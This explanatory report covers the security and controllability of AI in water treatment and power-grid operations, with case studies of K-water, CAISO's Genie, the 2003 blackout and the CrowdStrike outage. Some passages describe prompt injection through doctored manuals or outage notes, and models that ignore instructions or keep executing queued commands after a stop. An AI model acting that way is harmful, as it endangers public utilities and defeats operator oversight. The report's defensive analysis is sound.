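# Security and Control of AI in Critical Infrastructure

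## What critical infrastructure is and where AI is being attached to it

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, transport, telecoms, health care and finance, whose failure would endanger life or disrupt society. The companies and public bodies that run them have long used statistical software, and are now adding AI that doses chemicals, schedules pumps and writes control programs. This creates security and control problems because AI software changes often and attackers can use some of it against its owner. Anyone judging such an installation needs to know what could go wrong or be taken over, what would limit the harm, and who could check afterwards what happened.

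The US Congress wrote the most commonly cited American definition of critical infrastructure shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that losing them would badly damage security, the economy, or public health or safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), that definition is still law, the government now recognises 16 sectors, and private firms own much of the infrastructure in them. The definition proved awkward to apply. By 2006 a federal database held 77,069 assets, including petting zoos, while a later, stricter list had 1,404 in May 2021. Policy has since shifted partly from protecting individual assets to keeping functions running, so that less depends on any single part. This view is more useful for AI, because an AI failure at a water utility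 is only an inconvenience if the town's water keeps flowing.

Failures also spread from one sector to another. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes one possible path. A grid operator loses the microwave link that carries its monitoring and control signals, and a large generator goes offline. The resulting imbalance on the grid grows into a wide blackout, which cuts power to waterworks.

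### A water works and its control loops

A town waterworks might draw water from a river, add a coagulant (a chemical that makes dirt clump together and sink), filter the water, add chlorine to kill germs, and pump the result into a tank above the town. The computers and networks that monitor and control this equipment are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in the office.

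OT works through control loops. Suppose the engineers want 1 milligram of chlorine in every litre that leaves the works. That target is the setpoint. A sensor in the outlet pipe measures the chlorine actually present. A programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small industrial computer, compares the reading with the setpoint and adjusts the speed of a dosing pump. Then the sensor measures again. In the simplest scheme the correction is proportional to the gap:

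$$u = u_0 + K(r - y)$$

Here $u$ is the pump speed, $u_0$ its normal speed, $r$ the setpoint, $y$ the reading, and $K$ a constant the engineers tune. If $K$ is 50 percentage points of pump speed per milligram per litre, a reading of 0.8 makes the pump run 10 points faster than normal.

The weak spot is $y$, because the PLC relies solely on that reading. If the sensor sticks at 0.2 while the water is on target, the pump runs 40 points too fast and the operator's screen shows a chlorine shortage. An attacker can produce the same result by falsifying the reading, and can also change the setpoint, rewrite the PLC's program or alter what the operator sees.

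This is a closed loop, in which the output feeds back into the control. NIST distinguishes it from an open loop, where the pump would follow a fixed setting, and from manual mode, where people do everything. Loops can also be nested, with one loop supplying the setpoint for another. Nesting is older than AI and offers an obvious place to add it.

Engineers commonly sort this equipment into layers using the Purdue model. The version below follows CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, and adds examples from the town works.

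| Level | What sits there | In the town works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump, valves |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that runs the chlorine loop |
| 2 | Local supervision | Control-room screens with alarms and setpoints |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Archive of past readings, maintenance planning |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Email, billing, purchasing |

Waterworks with outlying wells and pumping stations also use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), in which a central server collects readings from distant controllers and sends them new setpoints. In one of NIST's examples, the server collects readings every 5 or 60 seconds. The controller at the pumping station runs the local process itself.

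These systems used to be isolated from the outside world. Owners have since connected them to office networks for remote access and business reporting, which has removed much of that isolation.

### Four ways to attach AI

In the mildest arrangement, the AI only gives advice. K-water, South Korea's public water company, fits vibration sensors to its pump motors, and software checks the data for signs of a misaligned shaft, a failing bearing or cavitation (damaging bubbles in the water). When it finds any, it raises an alert, and a person decides whether to open the motor. A false alert wastes an afternoon, but a missed fault is worse, especially once the staff have stopped making their own rounds.

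AI can also set targets for an ordinary controller. At the town works, a model might forecast tomorrow's demand and lower the pressure setpoint overnight to save electricity, while the PLC would still hold the pressure at whatever setpoint it was given. K-water's energy management similarly calculates the minimum pressure the pipes need and plans which combination of pumps to use. The controller can protect against bad targets in this arrangement, provided someone has programmed it to reject absurd setpoints.

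AI also controls equipment, and K-water already uses it this way at scale. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes models that run every one to five minutes and control valve openings, dosing rates and equipment schedules across eight treatment processes. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, sensors measure the water, the SCADA system collects the readings, and the AI computes control values and then switches equipment such as pumps on and off.

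Operators used to set the coagulant dose by hand after testing the water in the plant's laboratory and consulting a reference table, which took more than 30 minutes when the river changed suddenly. Software now sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, predicts the dose with a model suited to the conditions (with separate models for high turbidity, heavy rain and algae), injects it, and corrects it using the readings that come back. The models are mostly decision-tree methods and other fairly small statistical techniques trained on one to three years of the plant's own records, and none of them is a chatbot.

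Shin counts 43 plants and puts the savings at somewhat under $7 million a year. The same slides claim "zero human error", but that claim deserves less weight because they give no count of the doses the models got wrong. Outsiders confirm the basic arrangement. The American Water Works Association sent a delegation to the Hwaseong plant, and AWWA (2025) describes AI running the inlet valves, chemical dosing, filtration and energy use there. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government recorded that the plant can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day with 25 employees, and that humans are minimally involved in the dosing rates.

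The line between setting targets and driving equipment is blurry. A dosing rate, for example, is a number that a smaller device turns into the motion of a pump. The distinction depends on whether that device enforces its own limits or carries out any number it receives.

AI has the most power when it maintains and reprograms the control software itself. Siemens, the German engineering company, launched an AI agent for this work, meaning a model that plans and takes actions through software tools, in April 2026 (Elektroniknet, *AI agent for industrial automation with two new functions*, 2026). The agent writes PLC code, adapts existing logic, creates test routines and corrects its own mistakes, while engineers review the output "rather than building from scratch" (Siemens, *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*). In November, Siemens extended it to a control system used in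 chemicals, pharmaceuticals, and oil and gas (Siemens, 2026). The extension also covers water treatment and energy, according to a Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *西门子Eigen工程智能体付费许可数量三个月增长逾两倍，拓展至化工和制药行业* (2026).

Siemens also says in the brief that the tool is for engineering only and does not intervene in running plants. That limits what the tool can do directly, but the code it helps write will later run a plant. An AI that controls the chlorine pump still works within the limits the PLC enforces, whereas an AI that writes the PLC's program can remove those limits, by mistake or because someone tricked it, and the error may go unnoticed until a limit is needed. However, engineers can test a program for weeks before they load it, while a dosing command that takes effect in five minutes leaves little time for review. The most powerful way of attaching AI is therefore not necessarily the most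 dangerous, because the danger depends a good deal on whether engineers properly review what the AI produces.

### Safety, security and controllability

People often use "safe" for three different properties. Safety means that no accident harms people or property. Security means that nobody subverts the system by making it serve someone other than its owner while it appears to work normally. Controllability means that an authorised person or system can limit, override, stop or take over the AI in time.

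At the town works, safety and security can fail separately. If ash from a wildfire upstream washes into the river and the dosing model's training records contain nothing like it, badly treated water can reach the town even though nobody has tampered with the network. If an intruder steals an operator's password and doubles the chlorine setpoint, security has failed, but the water stays safe to drink because the engineers chose a dosing pump too small to reach a harmful level even at full speed.

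Controllability can fail even when everything else is in order. Suppose a water main bursts and the operator stops the AI to run the pumps by hand. The model halts, but the dozen pump commands it had already queued for the next hour still go out. The title of a Water Online trade article states the requirement: *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (2026).

Improving one property can damage another. A strict login protects the operator's screen but slows the operator down in an emergency. For this reason, NIST wants access controls that do not get in the operator's way and calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. A remote stop command makes an AI easier to control, but an attacker who gains access to it can halt the plant.

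### How a plant differs from an office

Office computers last three to five years. According to NIST, operational technology (OT) lasts 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, so a programmable logic controller (PLC) installed in 2011 may well still be running today.

Changing anything on such equipment is slow. Office computers get security updates automatically from a server, but with OT the vendor and the owner must both test an update first, the owner must schedule the outage days or weeks ahead, and the system may need to be revalidated. Some OT runs on operating systems whose makers no longer issue patches. Some lacks encryption, error logs or even passwords, and has no spare memory to add them.

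Operators also can't simply switch the plant off and restart it like an office computer, because a town depends on its water and the tanks hold a limited supply. NIST recommends designing for a gradual step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to manual operation. Manual operation requires people who can still do the work. Hwaseong runs on shifts of four, and only a drill would show whether four people could dose and filter the water by hand through a week of storms.

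### The central objection

The central objection to AI in critical infrastructure is that AI software changes quickly and is easy to subvert, so it should not be connected to these systems. Both concerns have merit.

OT owners rely on change control, which requires every change to a system to be recorded, tested and approved before it is made. In June 2026, RLCore announced a product for water plants that keeps learning while it works alongside the existing controls (RLCore, 2026). Such a system is slightly different every day, without an engineer having filed a change. The owner can test how it learns and set limits on its actions, but cannot test next month's version in advance.

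The more alarming risk is subversion. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. An agent that reads equipment manuals before writing PLC code could pick up such an instruction from a doctored manual. The CISA guidance concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

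Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make the broadest version of the case in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper argues that the same pattern is starting again with higher stakes. When a model fails at a bank, a customer may get a needless fraud alert, but when an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, "the power might go out and pipes run dry." Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace staff, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. They do not ask utilities to give up AI, but they want safeguards built in now, while that is still affordable.

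The objection is stronger for some installations than for others. K-water's dosing models take only numerical input, so they are not exposed to prompt injection, although they are exposed to false sensor readings. Engineers can also freeze such a model and test it like any other component. Refusing AI has drawbacks too, since the alternative at Hwaseong was an operator who needed half an hour to respond when the river turned muddy. The objection is strongest for agents that read documents and change control software, and the industry is moving toward using them. *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (Bluefield Research, 2025) reports that K-water agreed with OpenAI in October 2025 to develop language models for the water sector and frameworks for autonomous plant operation.

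Defenders of AI in infrastructure point to four safeguards. The first is monitoring, in which a simpler or better understood system watches the AI and can raise an alarm or block an action. The second is cybersecurity, which aims to keep attackers away from the AI, its data and its network. Engineers tend to trust the third, physical limits, more than the first two. Examples include the undersized dosing pump, an interlock that blocks a dangerous action unless a safe condition holds, and a separate safety system whose only task is to bring the plant to a safe state. The fourth is regulation with audits, which legally requires owners to test their systems, control changes and keep logs that let an outsider reconstruct what the AI did and who allowed it.

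## AI in electricity control rooms

Grid operators match electricity supply to demand from moment to moment and keep the flow on each power line low enough that the line doesn't overheat. In 2025 and 2026 they used AI mostly to forecast, check maintenance requests and answer questions. In these uses the AI only gives advice, so safety depends a good deal on whether the person making the decision notices when the software is wrong. The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 involved no AI, but it is a good test of whether people notice such errors.

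Operators worry that one failure will leave the grid unable to withstand another. Suppose three identical lines bring 1,800 megawatts into a city, and each can carry 1,000. Normally each carries 600. If one fails, the other two carry 900 each and no one loses power. But a second failure would push all 1,800 megawatts onto the last line, which would trip (disconnect itself) and black out the city. After the first failure, the operator has to cut the total flow into the city to 1,000 megawatts by starting power plants inside the city or, as a last resort, disconnecting customers.

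Control rooms use a program called real-time contingency analysis to work out what would happen to the grid if part of it failed next. Operators must run such an assessment every 30 minutes under reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory.

### What the AI does

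Forecasting is the most established use of AI in electricity control rooms. ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, has two AI forecasting tools. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can cut their use at short notice. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps and up to a week ahead in hourly steps, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). The main forecast averages seven fairly simple statistical models, and a neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. A bad forecast could leave operators counting on batteries that are empty at sunset, though they should see the error in live readings before then.

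ERCOT is also developing a tool to find errors in the data that feed its dispatch program, which calculates how much each power plant should generate. Those errors cause most of the odd prices in its market, and existing checks could miss some of them for more than six months. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper has turned to Google for AI forecasting, and that the New York Power Authority uses AI to analyse drone data on vegetation near its equipment.

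The most advanced use of AI in a named control room is in outage management. Owners of power plants and lines must ask the grid operator before taking equipment out of service for repairs. The operator could approve two outages that are harmless separately but harmful together. The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which also oversees reliability in much of the western US, gets about 700 new requests a day, and reviewing a day's outages takes around 40 hours of analysts' time.

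Each night, California ISO's AI system, Genie, goes through more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. It checks them against grid models and market effects, compares them with past outages, and searches them for keywords. Reviewers see its report, with the evidence for each recommendation, and make the decision themselves. These figures come from Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 engineering conference. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, which built Genie.

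The eight minutes measure the software's speed, not the staff's workload. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that during the 2025 pilot, California ISO's first measure of success was whether operators spent less total time reviewing outages, and that it was still establishing a baseline. Khuhro gives no figure for the change in review time or for problems the system missed. The account reports that looking up a procedure now takes seconds instead of minutes.

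Genie also reads free-text notes attached to the requests, so an attacker could try prompt injection by planting an instruction in a note. This might suppress a warning, but a reviewer would still have to approve the outage.

Operator assistants also suggest what to do. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built an early one, ChatGrid, that answered questions about the grid in plain language. PNNL (2024) cautioned that such tools "still need a human". In its newer design, which Khuhro describes, an AI agent checks for overloaded lines, looks for other paths for the power, and recommends an action. The agent then runs conventional contingency analysis on its recommendation. This check is sensible because language models invent data and sometimes ignore instructions, while the conventional program calculates from the physics of the grid. However, the check fails if the agent and the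 program use the same stale data.

PNNL is also working with Amazon's cloud business on tools for fast-moving emergencies such as wildfires, hurricanes and attacks (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026). In its 2025 review, ERCOT listed AI advice on emergency measures, such as disconnecting customers, only as a potential use.

None of these American grid operators reports an AI system that switches lines or tells power plants to raise or lower output without a person's approval. The closest case is in New South Wales, Australia, where software launched in early 2025 predicts rooftop solar output and "adjusts grid input dynamically", according to Switchgear Magazine's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power*, which drew on MIT Technology Review. The article does not specify what the software adjusts or who set its limits.

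Closed-loop use may well exist elsewhere, since these accounts cover few countries and leave out China. Even regulators lack full information. In September 2026, New York's regulator ordered utilities to list every AI system they use. Protective relays already act without approval, disconnecting faulty lines in a fraction of a second, but they follow fixed rules that engineers can test in advance.

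### The case for adoption

Supporters make their largest claims about planning. The US government's main effort is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to science, energy and national security. It reached 297 projects in its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) notes that the mission's grid projects include tools for operations, connection studies and real-time operator support.

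Connection studies test whether the grid can supply a large new customer, such as a data centre. Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told the July 2026 Genesis Mission summit that the simulations for these studies take "months, sometimes years" without AI and "literally minutes" with it. Some analyses run up to 1,000 times faster with AI, according to Stony Brook University's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit*.

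A conventional program solves the grid's equations afresh for every scenario. Hamann's group saves time by skipping most of that calculation, training a model on many grids and operating conditions until it can predict voltages and power flows directly. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* reports a successful validation on the layout of a real transmission grid. The laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a further $14.2 million project that aims for a billion scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second.

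If the model wrongly labeled one scenario in a million as safe, a full run of a billion scenarios would contain 1,000 such errors. Planners can use the conventional program to check every scenario the model labels as dangerous, but only a sample of those it labels as safe. They have time to check a sample because a new connection takes months or years to build.

AI might be useful sooner for a more routine task, processing applications to connect to the grid. Grid operators find that 80% to 90% of these applications are deficient, and the Department of Energy is developing AI agents that help applicants fix errors before they submit. According to POWER Magazine, connection studies could then start up to a year earlier. The magazine's *PJM Taps Google and Tapestry to Use AI for Grid Interconnection Planning* reports that PJM, North America's largest grid operator, is working with Google on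 AI tools for the connection queue.

Supporters also point to operators' workload. At the conference Khuhro describes, Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, argued that operators face more data and more scenarios, often with less experience of unusual conditions. Wind and solar output changes with the weather, and data centres add demand. An assistant that finds the three relevant documents among hundreds would help. Rejecting it also carries a risk, because overloaded operators miss things too.

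NERC has been fairly positive about AI. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the Department of Energy after a 2023 executive order on AI, focus on how AI could support reliability as the grid changes. Its security standards are more restrictive in practice. ERCOT wrote that some definitions in the standards may need revision before it can properly place protected systems in the cloud, where other industries often run machine learning.

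### The case for caution

Pendleton and colleagues argue that AI is spreading through infrastructure faster than anyone is building safeguards. They also point out that grids are coming to rely on AI, while AI relies on data centres that need power, water and telecoms. A storm that cuts power to a data centre could therefore take away an operator's AI assistant just when the operator needs it most. Backup generators reduce this risk, and so does running the model on the grid operator's own premises, which the Electric Power Research Institute is exploring.

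Dependence on a few suppliers makes the problem worse. The same three researchers warned in 2024 about heavy reliance on a handful of cloud companies, and several large outages have since proved them right. Genie runs in OATI's own data centres instead of the public cloud, but this makes California ISO dependent on OATI.

In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Robert M. Lee (2026) argues that many infrastructure owners do not monitor their OT networks, so after an incident they cannot work out what happened, when or why. He argues that AI would add automated decisions to networks that are already poorly understood. Lee also claims that electric grids and other industries are moving AI "into the control loop", but he names no grid operator that has done so.

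Lee is chief executive of Dragos, which sells OT monitoring, so he has a financial interest in recommending more of it. Dragos found that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 across the industry. Some of that gap may exist because better-run companies buy more monitoring. The threat is real, though. Lee attributes the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid to a group Dragos calls ELECTRUM, and says the same group attacked renewable energy management systems in Poland in December 2025. Owners now want AI to optimise systems of this kind.

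Lee's claim that operators can lose sight of their own systems does not depend on Dragos's figures, because it happened in Ohio in 2003.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, a utility serving northern Ohio, relied on a computer program to alert its control room when equipment failed. That afternoon the program stalled, and nothing alerted the control room that it had. The table is based on the April 2004 final report of the joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout. Times are local.

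| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Major lines still in service | The alarm program stalls and new alarms stop |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and trips at 44% of its rated load | No alarm |
| 15:32 | A second line sags into a tree and trips at 88% | No alarm |
| 15:41 | A third line trips after touching a tree, at 93% | No alarm, but operators begin to realise that their computers are not updating |
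| 16:05 | A fourth major line trips from overload | Operators can no longer stop the failures from spreading |

Within minutes the failures had spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

A neighbouring utility and others phoned FirstEnergy to report trouble, but the operators compared these reports with screens that showed nothing wrong. The company's computer staff knew that the servers running the alarm program had crashed. They restarted one server but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

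The regional organisation was supposed to provide a second check, but its program for estimating the state of the grid had stopped giving usable results, partly because an analyst had forgotten to switch automatic running back on after fixing an earlier fault. The program was working properly again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

The operators had the authority and the time to act. The task force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed, about a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost, could have prevented the blackout. The operators did not do this because they did not know they were in an emergency. Equipment did the most to limit the harm. Relays disconnected lines and generators before many of them were damaged, so most of the power could be restored within days.

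Investigators could reconstruct the afternoon's events from logs, phone recordings and instruments across the region, although many of the clocks were out of sync. The vendor's engineers took weeks to find the software fault. Two processes had written to the same data at the same moment, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

NERC standards now require grid operators to have a separate monitor that warns them when the alarm program fails. An AI agent that flags dangerous outages needs a similar monitor, because a report with no warnings looks the same whether the grid is fine or the agent has missed a dangerous outage.

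### What a human in the loop can catch

The 2003 operators were misled by the absence of alarms, and experiments suggest that this is a common problem. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had gauges that were always accurate, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while those without it noticed 97% of the same events. Students also followed wrong advice from the aid when the gauges contradicted it.

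This tendency to trust a machine over other evidence is called automation bias. Grid operators have more experience than students in a laboratory, but experience does not seem to remove the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that experts show it too, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

This weakens one of the answers given at the conference Khuhro describes. When asked how to handle a model that misses a critical event, the panel recommended testing it against older methods and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. Testing is sound advice, but reviewers are a weaker defence than they seem if they stop closely checking requests Genie has not flagged. Showing them the evidence behind every recommendation helps them reject false warnings, but does much less to help them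 notice problems Genie has missed.

How well human approval works also depends on the time available. A reviewer considering tomorrow's outages has hours and can ask a colleague or run another study. FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour between the first line failure and the last. Once the cascade began, the grid collapsed in minutes, with many of the failures seconds apart, which was too fast for anyone to approve each response. Human approval is therefore a reasonable safeguard for Genie's current job, but it would be a poor one for an AI that responds to a spreading failure. Engineers would instead have to set limits on that AI beforehand.

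The reviewers also have to keep their skills. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace staff who could step in, but skill can fade even if nobody loses a job. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the routine practice operators need, then leaves them to take over when conditions are unusual. California ISO could check for lost skill fairly easily by having reviewers assess some requests without Genie's report, and by planting a few known conflicts among the rest to see who catches them.

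## The CrowdStrike outage and software that changes without its user's decision

Even after a utility has thoroughly tested its software and its staff, the supplier can change the software overnight. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty file. More than 8 million Windows computers crashed and kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* notes that airlines, banks and health services were among the victims. The file contained no AI, but suppliers can change a hosted AI model in much the same way.

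CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to look for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, and loads early so that it can catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs do. An ordinary program that reads memory it shouldn't will usually crash alone, but the same error in a kernel driver like this one can stop the whole machine.

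### How one file stopped the machines

CrowdStrike updates Falcon by releasing new versions of the sensor, which contain program code, and by sending out content files, which list patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to match. Content files let the company respond quickly when attackers change their methods.

In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to this feature. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every content file had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.

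The file of 19 July had a specific pattern in that position. The sensor looked for the 21st item in a list of 20, read past the end of the list, and crashed Windows. Five checks could have prevented this or contained it:

| Check | Why it failed | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor | Nothing compared the inputs defined with the inputs supplied | An automatic comparison |
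| Automated tests | All 12 test cases used a wildcard in position 21 | Tests with a specific pattern in every position |
| Validating the file | The validator relied on the definition, which listed 21 inputs | A check against the inputs actually supplied |
| Reading the file on the customer's machine | The sensor did not check where the list ended | A check before each read |
| Release | The file did not go to a small group first | Release in stages, with a pause to watch for trouble |

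CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Mac and Linux machines were never at risk. The withdrawal protected Windows machines that connected later but did not repair those already crashing at each startup. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online ten days later.

Investigators had good evidence of what caused the crashes. Crashed machines saved a record of their memory, which showed which instruction in CrowdStrike's driver had failed. Microsoft published its own analysis of the crash, so the central finding does not rest only on CrowdStrike's account. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review its code.

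### Why waiting did not protect customers

CrowdStrike let customers run the newest version of its sensor or stay one or two versions behind, so that others would encounter faults first. This setting applied only to sensor versions. Content files went to all customers by a separate route, so even those two versions behind received the faulty file.

CrowdStrike correctly describes such a file as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver", but the file determined what the driver did next. To certify each new Windows sensor, CrowdStrike puts it through a Microsoft testing programme with the content files that exist at that time. The July file came months after sensor version 7.11, so those tests could not have included it either.

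Waiting could also miss faults, because months of service only show that software works under the conditions it has already run in. The mismatch had been in the sensor since February, but CrowdStrike released content for the new feature four times in March and April without trouble because none of those releases used the 21st input.

Customers can now choose where and when content updates arrive, and can subscribe to notes describing them. A hospital could update its office computers first and its ward computers a day later, but the ward computers would go that day without the newest protection.

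### When a supplier changes the model

An operator that uses a hosted AI model typically runs a small program on its own computers that sends requests to the supplier. The supplier can retrain or replace the model, rewrite its system prompt (standing instructions the model gets with every request), or change the tools it can use. None of these changes alters the program's name or version number, so the operator's software inventory shows no change. If the new model writes shorter reports on planned power-line repairs, it may fail to mention that two repairs conflict.

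*AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that works with utilities, gives other examples. A vendor may turn on an extra feature in software that the utility approved long ago, or staff may connect an approved tool to data it did not use before. The people who approve changes may not learn of either one. The recent AI incidents the paper describes happened outside the sector, so its argument is more about a gap in the rules than a record of harm.

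The rules are CIP-010, the North American grid's change-control standard, which covers computer systems whose failure or misuse would have a high or medium impact on the grid. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), the final draft of a revision marked up against the older text, shows how the approach is changing.

Under the older text, which still applies, a utility keeps a baseline of its systems that lists the operating system or firmware, installed commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. The utility must authorise and document any change that departs from the baseline, update the baseline within 30 days, and check that the change has not weakened its security controls. For high-impact systems, it must also test the change first where technically feasible.

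A model on the supplier's computers is not on that list, so Ampyx Cyber is right that an update can change a tool's behaviour without changing the baseline. CrowdStrike's faulty file would not have changed the baseline either, since the sensor's version stayed the same. Even if a model update did enter the process, the standard's tests check whether security controls still work, and a demand forecast can get worse without weakening any of them.

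The revision drops the list. Utilities will instead have to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of their security controls, and verify afterwards that those controls still work. FERC (2026), the federal regulator that approves NERC's standards, accepted the revision in March 2026. According to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), it takes effect on 1 July 2028, though utilities may adopt it earlier.

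Judging a change by its effect on behaviour suits AI better than a list of installed software does. If a utility uses AI to detect malicious code on a protected system, a model update could count as a change to a security control. But software that forecasts demand or reviews repair requests is not a security control, so the supplier could still change it without triggering the rule. The utility would have to cover it under its own procedures. (EU law will instead attach new duties to substantial changes in high-risk AI systems.)

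### When the model stays the same and the plant changes

A model can get worse even if its operator never changes it, because the plant or its surroundings change. Engineers call this drift. For example, a forecasting model might correctly learn that a town needs 1,000 megawatts from the grid on a hot afternoon. Over the next two years, households install solar panels that supply 150 megawatts on such afternoons. The grid now has to deliver only 850 megawatts, but the model still predicts 1,000, and change control doesn't catch the error because the software hasn't changed.

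Drift in a forecast is fairly easy to catch, since the true figure arrives the same day. The operator can track the average error over the last $n$ days:

$$\bar e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{forecast}_i - \text{actual}_i)$$

Averaging errors over many days makes a steady bias easier to detect, because ordinary errors go in both directions and largely cancel out. If daily errors typically vary by 50 megawatts and are independent, their average over 25 days varies by only about $50/\sqrt{25} = 10$ megawatts, so a steady bias of 30 megawatts would be noticeable. Detection takes longer in practice because real errors are not independent. For example, a heatwave affects several days in a row.

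A model's errors are harder to measure when the events it detects are rare. A model that looks for failing pumps may run for a year without a pump failing, so staff can't tell whether it would catch one. Engineers can run it on recordings of past faults, but the plant has changed since those recordings were made.

The usual remedy for drift is retraining, which produces a new model that needs testing. K-water's dosing software partly avoids the problem by using later readings to correct its dose. Systems that keep learning while they run go further, but they change constantly.

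### Patching fast and changing slowly

Delaying every change would keep an operator's systems predictable, but it would also leave known security flaws open. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, and that researchers found most of them with the help of AI. *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier* (Olivier, 2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in July, up from 309 a year earlier.

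Attackers used only about 1.4% of these flaws, or 1,363, according to VulnCheck figures cited in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). An operator that rushed to install every patch would risk many untested changes to close flaws, most of which nobody was attacking. The 1.4% figure is a minimum because it covers only attacks that someone detected and reported, and attackers will use some of the remaining flaws later.

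Attackers have also become faster. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst quoted in *Google* (Greig, 2026), thinks attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a product and work out what the patch fixed. If so, an operator that waits to install a patch becomes more exposed once the patch is public.

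In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to rank software flaws by risk, fix the riskiest quickly and put off the rest. Agencies ask whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether it would give them partial or total control. For the worst combination of answers, agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in. The mildest flaws can wait until the next major upgrade (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*).

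The order does not bind privately owned utilities, but its reasoning applies to them too. A waterworks should quickly patch a flaw in its remote-access server, while the same flaw in a controller that staff can reach only from inside the works can probably wait for planned maintenance. Disconnecting a system from the internet can also lengthen the deadline, which gives an operator an alternative to installing an untested patch or leaving the flaw exposed. This works only if the plant can run without the connection, which rules it out for a plant that depends on a hosted model.

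Ranking is less useful for AI updates, because a supplier may combine several changes in one update. A new model might resist prompt injection better and also give different advice about pumps. The operator has to accept both changes or neither. Contracts could require suppliers to deliver security fixes separately where possible, but a fix made by retraining the model may be impossible to separate from the retraining's other effects.

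Hosted services may also start changing faster. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, requires suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. A utility that shares a supplier with a federal agency could get fixes sooner but have less time to test them.

### Which remedies would work

Keeping the model at a fixed version is the easiest remedy for silent updates. Some AI suppliers let customers select dated versions, although these are eventually retired. But a fixed version helps only if it covers everything that affects behaviour. Cautious CrowdStrike customers had fixed the version of the sensor but still received the content update that caused the outage. An operator that fixes the model version is similarly exposed if the supplier can still edit the system prompt.

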